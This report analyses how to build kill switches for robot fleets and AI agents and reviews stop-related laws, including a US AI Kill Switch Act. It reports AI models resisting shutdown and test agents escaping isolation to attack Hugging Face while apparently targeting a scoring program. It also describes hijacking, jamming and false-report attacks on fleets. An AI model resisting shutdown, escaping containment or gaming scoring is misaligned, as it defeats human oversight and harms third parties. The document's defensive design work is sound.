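Suppose a company runs 10,000 delivery robots and wants a kill switch that would still work after an intruder had taken over its backend. If the control room's stop button worked through the servers that send out deliveries, the intruder could disable it or trigger it. A better design needs several parts, most of which add cost or delay. Some make the stop harder to block but easier to trigger wrongly, or the reverse.

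### A channel that can only stop

The stop order should use servers and staff logins separate from the backend's, and ideally a different network. Otherwise whoever controls the backend also controls whether the order goes out. Separation also helps during ordinary overloads, such as the one that slowed Waymo's emergency hotline in San Francisco.

A second channel costs money, since each robot needs another receiver and perhaps another mobile subscription. It also gives attackers another way in. The company can limit that danger by building a receiver that can only start the robot's stopping routine. Someone who stole the channel's keys could then halt the robots but couldn't steer them, watch through their cameras or change their software. The receiver must also be impossible to reprogram over the ordinary network, or an attacker could tamper with it as the Triton malware tried to tamper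 with a chemical plant's safety controllers.

Each order needs proof of where it came from, which Poland's railway stop signal lacked. The sender can sign the order with a private key, as manufacturers do with software updates. The order should also name the robots it covers, carry a number that the sender never reuses, and expire after a minute or so. Otherwise, somebody could record a genuine order and send it again the following week. Chepuri and Srivastava point out a related danger with signed robot missions. If a crash returns a robot's memory to an earlier state, the robot may lose its record of having used a mission and accept it again.

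These checks can block a genuine stop order if a key has expired or a robot's clock is wrong. A reasonable compromise is to give each robot an ordinary stop button that anyone can press, since it halts only that machine, and to require a signature for orders sent to many robots.

### A stop below the AI model

Some AI models resist being shut down, so the stop switch shouldn't rely on the model to obey. A firmer instruction may not help. In one experiment that Perez describes, most models resisted more often when researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the developer's standing instructions, which should carry more weight. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) shows that false safety warnings can also halt a robot, and that filtering out such warnings would remove real ones too.

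The company should therefore put the switch in ordinary software or hardware, between the model and whatever it controls. This is difficult for software agents. Developers usually build them with ready-made kits called frameworks, which include controls for pausing an agent, cancelling its work or setting a time limit. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, and found that none reliably prevented further actions.

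The main fault appears when an agent does two things in the same step. Suppose it decides to pay a supplier and email a confirmation. The payment needs a manager's approval, so the framework pauses it, but the email still goes out. The manager may then reject the payment after the supplier has received the confirmation. All five frameworks that can pause for approval before an action had this fault. In some tests, actions also took effect after the user had cancelled the work or the time limit had passed.

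When Khan ran real AI models on unmodified frameworks, an action went through despite a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more ordinary customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the fault did not appear. An operator could easily use such a framework for months without learning that the pause control is unreliable.

Khan's remedy is a small separate program that has to approve every action before it takes effect. It blocked all the violations in the tests and added about a millisecond to each action. But it can't block an action that bypasses it, so the developer has to close off every other route to the outside world.

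Robots need a similar barrier in front of their motors, such as the fast collision monitor described earlier. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a slower AI reviewer that checks whether the robot's behaviour makes sense. They warn that a reviewer built on the same model as the robot's planner may share the planner's weaknesses, and that an overly cautious monitor will often stop the robot unnecessarily.

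### Signed missions

A kill switch helps only after somebody notices a robot misbehaving. AuthGuard-R, which Chepuri and Srivastava published in September 2026, is meant to prevent misbehaviour by rejecting any action outside the job a person signed.

In their example, a hospital robot has to take a package of medicine to Nurse Station 101 by 14:30. Software turns the operator's request into a structured mission that lists the robot, package, destination, permitted areas and sensors, and expiry time. The operator checks and signs the mission. The AI model then proposes actions. A conventional program compares each proposal with the signed mission, and a separate safety program checks for dangers such as collisions. The robot acts only if both programs approve.

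AuthGuard-R also labels information by its source. A notice that Station 101 has closed may lead the robot to stop and ask for help, but only a newly signed mission can change the destination. Riskier actions need more signatures. Driving along a public corridor might require one signature, entering a restricted area two, and disabling a safety device a set number of signatures from a larger group.

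If a signature is invalid, a detail is missing or a check crashes, the program rejects the action. This could leave a robot stuck somewhere dangerous, so the operator can authorise a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, removing any dangerous force the robot is applying, or returning to a marked safe position.

The prototype rejected the 11 hand-written actions described earlier and all 109 that the AI models proposed, and it accepted seven legitimate ones. Seven is too few to show that false rejections would be rare, because a program that wrongly rejected a third of legitimate actions would still have about a 6 per cent chance of accepting seven in a row.

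An early version let a robot return to its base even when its battery wasn't low, because the mission left out the low-battery requirement. The program enforced exactly what the mission contained, so a badly written mission would produce bad behaviour even with a valid signature.

Chepuri and Srivastava haven't yet tested AuthGuard-R in a simulator or on a robot. AuthGuard-R depends on accurate information about the robot's position. If the robot is in Room 103 but its software places it in Room 101, AuthGuard-R may approve a delivery to the wrong room. It also offers no protection if somebody floods the network or cuts the power.

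### A safe state for each system

A stop order has to put each system into a safe state, and the right one depends on what the system does.

| System | Suitable safe state | Risk of halting on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Parked out of traffic, with doors that open | Other vehicles hit it, or it blocks an ambulance |
| Driverless truck | On the hard shoulder with warning lights on | A driver behind sees it too late |
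| Delivery drone | Landed on clear ground | It falls |
| Sidewalk robot | Stopped clear of ramps and crossings | It blocks a wheelchair user or a road |
| Warehouse robot | Brakes on, load held | It drops its load |
| Trading agent | Open orders cancelled and no new ones | A half-finished trade leaves its owner exposed |
| Payment agent | Outgoing transfers frozen | Legitimate payments miss their deadlines |

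Engineers design industrial machines to stop in one of three ways: cutting the power at once, braking under power and then cutting it, or braking and leaving the power on. The first is the hardest for an attacker to block, because it needs almost no working software. But it would crash a drone and might leave a robotaxi in the fast lane.

The gentler stops depend more on software, which an attacker may control. An operator can't rely on a hijacked robotaxi to park itself. The operator could install a second, much simpler controller that can only slow the car and steer it to the side of the road, but it would need its own sensors and testing. If the car still didn't slow down, a last-resort circuit could cut power to the motor. A drone has no equally good last resort, though some carry parachutes, which add weight.

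### Stopping on lost contact

An attacker who can't forge a stop order may still block it by jamming the robots' radios. The company can counter this by letting each robot run only while it holds a recent signed permission. When the permission expires, the robot goes to its safe state. Anyone who blocks the channel also blocks the renewals, so the robots stop anyway. Some trains use the same principle and brake if the driver releases a pedal.

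The permissions have to come from the separate stop channel. If the backend issued them, an intruder there could keep renewing them.

The disadvantage is that anything that interrupts the channel, such as a jammer, a mobile network failure or a crashed server, would now halt robots that are working properly. If a lost link caused the Wuhan outage, something similar happened to Baidu's cars. A jammer can halt only the robots within its range, but a failure of the server that issues permissions could halt all 10,000.

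A longer permission makes these false stops less likely. Suppose each permission lasts ten minutes and the robots renew it every two. The server could then be down for eight minutes before any robot had to stop. A direct stop order works within seconds if it gets through, but if an attacker blocked it, a hijacked robot could keep going for up to ten minutes. In that time, a delivery robot at 6 km/h would travel about a kilometre, and a robotaxi at 50 km/h would travel more than 8 kilometres.

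A very short permission would cause many false stops, because radio links drop out in tunnels and between tall buildings. If each of the 10,000 robots lost contact for more than ten seconds once a week, a ten-second permission would cause about 1,400 false stops a day. A trading agent in a data centre has a much more reliable connection and can lose money much faster, so a limit of a few seconds makes more sense there. Many exchanges already offer a version of this, "cancel on disconnect", which cancels a customer's open orders if the connection drops.

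The response can also be gradual. After a few minutes without a renewal, a robot could stop accepting new deliveries and head for a parking place while its permission was still valid. A short outage would then delay some parcels without leaving a street full of stopped robots. An attacker who kept jamming the signal could still halt every robot nearby, so the company has to choose a safe state that the public could tolerate for hours.

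### How many people should have to agree

With quorum approval, a stop order takes effect only when a set number of separate holders of signing keys agree. In a hypothetical company, each holder has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, meaning an attacker can use their key, and a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable when the company needs a stop. All these events are independent.

| Rule | Attacker can cause a false stop | Company's stop is blocked |
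|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% | 0.1³ = 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7% | 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% |
| All three | 0.05³ = 0.01% | 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% |

If any one of three holders can order a stop, an attacker needs only one key to trigger it, and the stop fails only if all three holders are unreachable. If all three must agree, one unreachable holder can block it. If two of the three must agree, an attacker needs at least two keys. Assuming each holder independently has a 0.05 chance of being compromised, there are three ways to compromise exactly two, each with probability 0.05² × 0.95, and one way to compromise all three, with probability 0.05³. The chance that at least two holders are unreachable is calculated the same way, with 0.1 in place of 0.05.

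Requiring two of three holders to agree leads to fewer false stops and fewer blocked stops than relying on a single holder. Compared with letting any one of three holders act, it reduces false stops by 13.5 percentage points but increases blocked stops by 2.7 points. If the company expects to face both situations equally often, letting any one holder act is better only when a blocked stop would do more than about five times as much harm as a false one. The difference in harm may well be that large for agents that move money, but this is less likely for robotaxis in heavy traffic.

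The table understates how often a stop would be blocked, because a compromised holder could also refuse to sign. If every compromised holder refused, each holder would be unavailable 14.5 per cent of the time, and the two-of-three rule would fail to deliver a stop 5.7 per cent of the time instead of 2.8.

If the holders sign permissions to keep running instead of orders to stop, the probabilities of a false stop and a blocked stop swap. When the robots need renewals from two of the three holders, two unreachable holders cause a false stop (2.8 per cent), and an attacker needs two keys to keep the robots running against the company's wishes (0.7 per cent). A company that mainly fears a blocked stop might prefer this arrangement.

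These figures hold only if the three holders' failures are independent. Suppose the holders all sign through one login system, and an attacker who breaks into it can use all three keys. If that system has a 5 per cent chance of being breached and a 10 per cent chance of being down, every rule in the table is at least as vulnerable to both failures as a single holder. Even a 2 per cent chance of a breach would raise the risk of a false stop under the two-of-three rule from 0.7 to about 2.7 per cent (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725). The holders therefore need separate logins and devices, and preferably different employers or at least different offices.

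### Cancelling authority that an agent has passed on

An operator can easily believe that a software agent's work has stopped when some of it is still running elsewhere. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an operator who cancels a task and receives a confirmation, then revokes the agent's credential and sees its program exit. All three signs are genuine, but another program can still read a message the agent left in a queue and complete a reservation with an outside provider.

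In Zhu and Wang's proposed procedure, a central record first retires the agent's authority, so nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each outside provider then blocks anything that relies on the old authority and reports what it had already accepted. A coordinator compares the reports and checks for messages still in transit between providers. The result is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". If a provider doesn't answer, the result is indeterminate, however long the operator waits. An indeterminate result is more useful than a false assurance, because staff know they need to keep looking.

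In a small test, an action that the agent had already scheduled still went through when the operator only cancelled the task, or retired the authority without putting up barriers. When the operator did both, retiring the authority and putting up barriers, the test system rejected the action. The method needs cooperation from every company involved, and a provider that offers no way to check or block its work cannot contribute to a confirmed stop.

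Cancelling every connected program would be simpler, but some of them may also work for other people. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that keeps a shared agent running as long as it has at least one independent authorisation. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes letting an agent delegate only part of its own authority, and never for longer than its own permission lasts.

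*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking a credential should also invalidate every credential derived from it. But the OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revoking derived credentials a largely unsolved problem. The foundation has a standard for sending security alerts between companies in nearly real time, which helps only if the companies adopt it.

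The OpenID paper also suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows, because a time limit alone is a weak control on a fast agent. An agent that places five orders a second can place 3,000 during a ten-minute permission. If its credential allows only 20 orders, it can place no more than that, even if the credential is revoked late.

Revoking an agent's access automatically is faster than waiting for a person to do it, but it can cut off a legitimate agent. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted a decoy credential and cut off any agent that used it. Three attacking agents lost access within a minute of being offered the decoy, and the system denied their 58 later requests while other agents kept working. In another run, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key tried the decoy anyway and lost access too.

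### A restart that is harder than the stop

An intruder who can restart a fleet can undo a stop, so restarting should need more approval than stopping. Suppose any two of the three key holders can stop the robots, but all three must approve a restart. Under the illustrative figures, an attacker would have only about a 0.01 per cent chance of holding enough keys to restart them. There would also be a 27.1 per cent chance that at least one key holder was unreachable and the company had to wait. That risk of delay would be unacceptable for a stop, but delaying a restart mostly costs a delivery company money. A fleet that carries blood to hospitals would need a quicker procedure or another means of delivery.

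Before restarting, the company has to find out how the intruder got in, replace the keys and cancel any orders left over from before the stop. It can then restart a small group and watch it. According to Perez, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a US government order, trained a filter to block the known way around the model's safeguards, and then restored access in stages.

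Software agents can also repeat work when they restart. Khan found that LangGraph could run an action again if the agent had completed it shortly before a pause, so a purchasing agent might place the same order twice. Three other frameworks avoided this by keeping track of completed work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends separate "suspended" and "retired" states, so that cutting off an agent doesn't delete the records investigators will need.

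### Limits that work before anyone reacts

Even a good kill switch takes time to use, so the company should also limit what an intruder can do in the meantime. It can divide the 10,000 robots into 20 cells, each with its own keys and servers, so that a breach of one cell exposes only 500 robots. Vivek and colleagues recommended a similar division for connected cars.

Cells make small breaches more common and total ones much rarer. Suppose each set of servers has a 1 per cent chance of a breach each year. With one set, the company loses control of all 10,000 robots about once a century. With 20 independent sets, it has about an 18 per cent chance of losing at least one cell in a given year (1 − 0.99²⁰), but almost no chance of losing them all. Either way, it loses control of an average of 100 robots a year. Using cells also means the company has to pay for 20 sets of servers and keep 20 sets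 of keys safe.

A supplier shared by all the cells can expose the whole fleet to a single breach. If all 20 cells use the same company's login software, and that software has a 0.5 per cent chance of being breached each year, the operator could still lose all 10,000 robots about once in 200 years, and adding more cells would not reduce that risk.

The operator must also choose which robots to group together. If each cell covers one city, a breach could halt 500 robots in that city. If the operator spreads each cell over ten cities, the same breach would halt about 50 in each, which is much less likely to block anything important. But staff in every city would then have to work with several cells, and might connect them for convenience.

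Staged updates limit the damage from bad software in a similar way. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed. Many crashed again whenever they started, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. An accidental mismatch between the update and the software that read it caused the failure.

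CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages, but it sent this update to everyone at once because it was a small file describing new threats, and customers needed such files quickly. A robot company could easily make the same mistake by testing new driving software carefully while sending maps, settings or an AI model's standing instructions straight to the whole fleet. It would be safer to send every change to perhaps 100 robots first, then to one cell, and to continue only if both groups behaved normally. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases for its threat files too.

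Staging updates delays urgent fixes, which gives attackers more time to exploit a known flaw. It also works poorly against a patient attacker, whose update might behave normally until the whole fleet has installed it.

Fixed caps limit the damage even before anyone notices the attack. Halving a robot's top speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, and engineers can build the cap into a motor controller that remote updates can't change. A bank or exchange can enforce a cap on spending, much as brokers enforce trading limits. But a cap on each agent may not be enough. If a company lets 2,000 purchasing agents each spend $1,000 an hour, and staff take six hours to notice a hijacking, the loss could reach $12 million. The company also needs a cap on the agents' combined spending, set high enough for its busiest legitimate day.

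### Robots that may receive lies

Robots that coordinate need rules for handling false reports. *RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 34 published methods for coordinating robots and found that every one was vulnerable to a robot that sends false information. Liu and colleagues recommend assuming that some robots in a fleet are hostile, but only four of the 61 defences they collected cover communication between robots.

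Robots can guard against false reports by believing a report only if enough other robots confirm it, provided they verify identities before counting confirmations. If at most three robots are lying, matching reports from four robots must include an honest one. But Gil, Kumar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks* that a single malicious robot can pose as a large number of others, so without identity checks it could send all four reports itself.

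*Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023) describes robots that accuse any neighbour they see misbehaving and use the accusations to build a shared blocklist. An older method needs a network that would stay connected after losing any 2*F* robots, where *F* is the number of liars. The blocklist method needs one that would stay connected after losing any *F*. With three liars, that means losing three robots instead of six, so the method would work in sparser groups.

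A radio signal can itself provide evidence about who sent it. Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, designed a rule that weights each neighbour's messages using such evidence. A designer has to choose between better coordination and finishing the job sooner. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists other approaches, including one in which robots spend tokens to send messages, so that a misbehaving robot eventually runs out.

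RoboRebound combines a defence against false information with a stop that works below the control software. Each robot gets two small chips, which cost about €3 each. One sits between the sensors and the main computer, and the other between the main computer and both the motors and the radio. The chips record what passes through them, and the main computer can't alter that record without detection.

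Every few seconds, a robot sends its recent log to its neighbours. They rerun its control software on the recorded sensor readings and send back an approval if the result matches what the robot did. The motor chip needs recent approvals from at least *F* + 1 robots, so if no more than *F* are hijacked, at least one approval must come from an honest robot. Without enough approvals, the chip puts the robot into its safe state. A hijacked robot can't avoid this stop by refusing the check or driving out of range, because its approvals will expire.

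Gandhi and colleagues simulated 25 robots travelling to a destination and let an attacker take over one of them. Without protection, the hijacked robot's false messages kept the others away from the destination until the simulation ended. With RoboRebound, the hijacked robot soon lost its approvals and shut down, and the rest arrived. No uncompromised robot stopped by mistake in any of their experiments.

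The hijacked robot still has a few seconds to do damage. The robots in Ocado's warehouses can move at 8 metres per second, so one could travel 32 metres during the four seconds between checks in the simulation. The method also requires control software that always gives the same output for the same input, which rules out many robots that run on large AI models. It probably wouldn't catch a robot that obeyed a misleading sign, because neighbouring robots would rerun the same software on the same image and get the same wrong answer.

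### What operators can use today

Many of the simpler measures are already in use, but most of those designed for AI agents and cooperating robots exist only in papers or prototypes.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Signed commands and updates | Common, but not universal |
| Emergency stop independent of the main software | Standard on industrial robots |
| Automatic response to lost contact | Common on drones, and available on many exchanges |
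| Staged updates and fixed caps | In use, though coverage varies |
| Short-lived credentials for programs | Available from major cloud companies |
| Khan's gate for agents' actions | Software that anyone can install |
| Confirmed revocation across several companies | Paper and a small test |
| AuthGuard-R's signed missions | Prototype without a robot |
| RoboRebound's approvals from other robots | Simulation and laboratory hardware |

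Some products are starting to fill the gap for software agents. NVIDIA's Sentry, a hardware design, monitors agents from outside the computer they run on. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports NVIDIA's claim that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its permitted environment. If the claim is accurate, that would be fast enough for almost any purpose.

No public source seems to describe a robotaxi or delivery company with a stop channel that works independently of its backend. Some companies may have one and keep the details secret, which would be reasonable. No one appears to have published a test of a complete design on a working fleet either, and the parts could easily interfere with one another. For example, a company might cut off a breached server and find that the server also issued the robots' permissions to run. Practice stops in one cell at a time could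 reveal such problems, and parking 500 delivery robots on a quiet night would inconvenience few people.

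## Who must be able to stop a fleet, and who may order it

Most laws that apply to commercial fleets aim to make them harder to hijack. Few require a way to stop the machines, and even fewer let a public authority order a stop while the fleet is running. The table is current to December 2026 and includes one American bill that has not become law.

| Rule | Key dates | Stop required |
|---|---|---|
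| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | All new cars sold in the EU since July 2024 | None |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Issued January 2025; software from model year 2027, hardware from 2030 | None |
| US restriction on foreign-made drones | December 2025 | None |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most duties from 11 December 2027 | None |
| EU Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Remote stop for some self-moving machines |
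| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Originally August 2026 and August 2027; the Commission proposed a delay | Stop control for high-risk systems |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | Introduced July 2026 | Shutdown capability for the largest AI models |

### Securing machines and their updates

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the EU, an approval authority has to check how the company manages the risk of hacking. UN Regulation 155 sets the requirements, which cover the company's servers as well as the car and include monitoring for attacks after the sale. Regulation 156 requires the company to protect each software update against tampering. If an update fails, the car must return to its previous software or go into a safe state.

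An authority can withdraw its approval from a carmaker that stops meeting these rules, but that mainly prevents new sales. The United States hasn't joined the treaty behind these rules, and American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The road-safety regulator's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary, though the regulator can order a recall for a safety defect.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most other connected products sold in the EU. It treats a manufacturer's cloud service as part of the product if the product can't work without that service, so the Act should cover a flaw like the one in DJI's vacuum servers. Manufacturers will have to supply security updates, generally for at least five years. Since September 2026 they have also had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw. The hijacking of Ecovacs vacuums would probably have triggered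 that duty, but Unitree's Bluetooth flaw probably wouldn't have, because only researchers seem to have used it.

The Machinery Regulation will cover warehouse robots and probably sidewalk robots, but not cars or aircraft. Manufacturers will have to build safety controls that can withstand foreseeable malicious attacks. Where relevant, a machine that moves on its own must let a supervisor stop it remotely. The supervisor's controls may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, which limits what an intruder could do with a supervisor's stolen login. But the intruder might still be able to restart a machine that had been stopped.

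### Keeping out foreign suppliers

Security rules of this kind offer little protection if the manufacturer is the threat. The US connected-vehicle rule addresses this threat by banning the import and sale of cars whose wireless communication equipment or automated driving software comes from companies with certain ties to China or Russia. It applies to vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, so it wouldn't cover a city bus like the Yutong that Ruter tested in Norway. The Commerce Department left heavier vehicles for a separate rule.

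The Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment, stopped approving new foreign-made drone models and key parts in December 2025. Models it had already approved stayed legal to sell and fly. In January 2026 the commission exempted some others, including drones the Pentagon had vetted, initially until 1 January 2027.

These bans make it harder for a foreign government to disable a fleet through its manufacturer. They do little against an intruder who breaks into an American operator's servers, and they leave existing machines in use.

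### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state, a term the Act doesn't define. The system's supplier must build the control, and the organisation using the system must assign somebody who can operate it.

The requirement does not cover most of the fleets in this report. Trading isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Cars and drones come under separate vehicle and aviation laws, and the Act only obliges the European Commission to take its requirements into account when writing new rules under those laws. Warehouse robots are the most likely to be covered, if AI performs a safety function and the machine needs an outside safety assessment.

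The Act's dates are also unsettled. The original text set August 2026 for listed uses, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so companies need to check which timetable applies to their systems.

Perez points out that no public authority may press the stop button required by Article 14. An organisation using a high-risk system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and must inform the supplier and the authorities. National authorities can demand a recall, which may include disabling the system, but they can give the company up to fifteen working days to comply. Trading losses can build up much faster than that, as when Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

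Responsibility can also move to a company that is less able to stop the system. If a warehouse operator substantially modifies a high-risk robot, it takes over the supplier's legal duties for that robot. The original developer may still run the AI model on its own servers, but it then owes the operator only information, technical access and other help with meeting the Act's requirements.

### Authorities that can order a stop

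Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in seven. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which have little to do with fleets, but if those are counted as one, the share is still only seven of 28. Only three of the seven provide a way to stop a system that is already running: the EU AI Act, a South Korean law and a Vietnamese law.

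The Korean law comes closest to an emergency stop by government order. The head of any central government agency can require a company to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the government can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an official could order a company to use one it doesn't have. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and suppliers to respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system. State agencies can also order a suspension.

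This count understates how easily the law can stop robotaxis, because Perez left out vehicle codes and other laws that regulate an existing activity. Texas, for example, must suspend or restrict an automated vehicle that isn't in safe working condition. In 2021, California suspended Pony AI's driverless testing permit, and China stopped issuing new permits after the Wuhan outage. Aviation authorities can ground aircraft, and the market-access rules described earlier require brokers to block some orders before they reach an exchange.

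A permit suspension can be slow. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, and Cruise then halted its driverless service nationwide. The suspension worked because Cruise controlled its cars and obeyed. If an intruder had controlled them, the state would have been sending its order to a company that could not stop them.

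For software agents, Perez lists six places to intervene: the AI model, the agent's connections to outside tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the computer chips and the power supply. Different companies often control them. No law that Perez examined covers the last four, so a government that needed a cloud company's help would have to rely on other legal powers or on goodwill. Security companies and internet registries cooperated voluntarily against the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

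### The incident behind the AI Kill Switch Act

The leading American proposal came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, with no outside attacker involved. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The agents got around their isolation by communicating through a shared store of software components that they were meant to read but not change, and some then reached the open internet.

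Early reports said the aim was to steal the answers to the test. Perez cites an independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which found that the agents seemed to focus mainly on how the automatic scoring program worked. Hugging Face had no way to get the agents shut down.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu called it "urgent, common sense legislation" (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*).

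### Who the bill would cover

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. A company is covered only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- It operates such a system, or a larger system that incorporates one.
- It makes the technology available to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
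- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Most fleet operators would fall outside this definition. A robotaxi company that used $60 million of computing to develop its driving software wouldn't be covered, however many cars it had. A delivery company that ran its robots on a covered model bought from another company would meet the first condition, but probably not the second, because its customers receive parcels rather than access to the model. A large platform that rents out trading agents would come closer to being covered. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* also says the revenue threshold would likely limit the bill mainly to major AI developers and systems builders.

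The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. A later rule could therefore cover more fleet operators, though the Secretary would have to consider the cost to small businesses.

Even an operator outside the definition could lose its fleet if an order shut down the model its robots ran on.

### What the government could order

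Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down. They would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

The Secretary, acting through the head of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, could order any of these measures after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a covered incident had occurred. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, an AI system hiding its actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

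A hijacking could qualify as an incident, because an agent that follows a thief's planted instructions is arguably pursuing a goal its operator didn't intend. A large enough loss would qualify regardless. The emergency power begins only after an incident has happened. A credible warning of an imminent hijacking wouldn't be enough for an order, though it could justify milder measures under the rules the Secretary would write.

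After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model and its operating records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied, which the government would then verify. The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company that just met the revenue threshold, $20 million is about 15 times its average daily revenue from the technology.

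The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended once the agents reached the open internet, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the test used a model OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers technology that a company offers to others.

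In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair that month, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which somebody would have to reintroduce it. Progress in the Senate also looks difficult. Kennedy's separate bill had no timetable for a vote in September, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the same month.

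### Arguments about a government stop power

Supporters argue that nothing currently requires developers of powerful models to keep a working shutdown control. A company also has a financial reason to hesitate before stopping its fleet, because it pays for the stop immediately, while other people may bear much of the harm if the fleet continues to operate. Letting a public official order a stop may reduce that problem.

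A dedicated law could also be fairer than improvising with laws written for other purposes. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models relied on export controls, and the government published no specific national-security finding for it. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites this as an awkward use of export law. Anthropic disputed the order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process.

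Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. Voters who want companies to have the switch don't necessarily want the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when to use it.

A government could abuse the power, for example by shutting down a company it disliked during a political dispute. Under the bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the shutdown would continue during the review. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, which would have no deadline for deciding. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for a restart. Perez recommends adding both, along with written reasons and limits on the disruption to other users, which seems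 sensible.

The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that mandatory kill switches would give attackers a new target. The Clipper Chip was a 1993 encryption device with built-in access for the American government, and researchers found a serious flaw in it the following year. The article concedes the comparison is imperfect, because the chip exposed private messages while a kill switch threatens a service's availability.

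Much of this danger already exists, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can normally turn it off, as Anthropic did in June without a kill switch law. The bill would also leave the controls with the company, so officials wouldn't have a remote switch for an attacker to steal. A more specific risk is a forged government order, because the bill doesn't explain how a company should verify that an order is genuine. In Poland, anyone who could imitate the right signal could stop the trains.

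CyberScoop also warns about essential services, since banks, power grids and water systems increasingly use AI agents. The Secretary would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability, but the emergency power requires only a "proportionate" response and doesn't separately mention infrastructure. The measures the Secretary would have to consider requiring include switching customers to a backup. Perez goes further and proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI shutdown, such as triaging patients or authorising payments.

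Foreign customers also have reason to object to a developer's kill switch. Oslo's transport operator worried that a Chinese company could disable its buses, and European companies could likewise worry that an American developer could disable their AI agents. The switch also can't stop copies of a model that customers have downloaded and run on their own computers, so requiring one might push some customers towards such models.

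### Why the means to stop was missing

Perez used 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database to study how often anyone had stopped harmful AI systems. Perez excluded cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. In 972 of them, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while the harm was happening. Perez did not count withdrawing a product after the harm was complete as stopping it.

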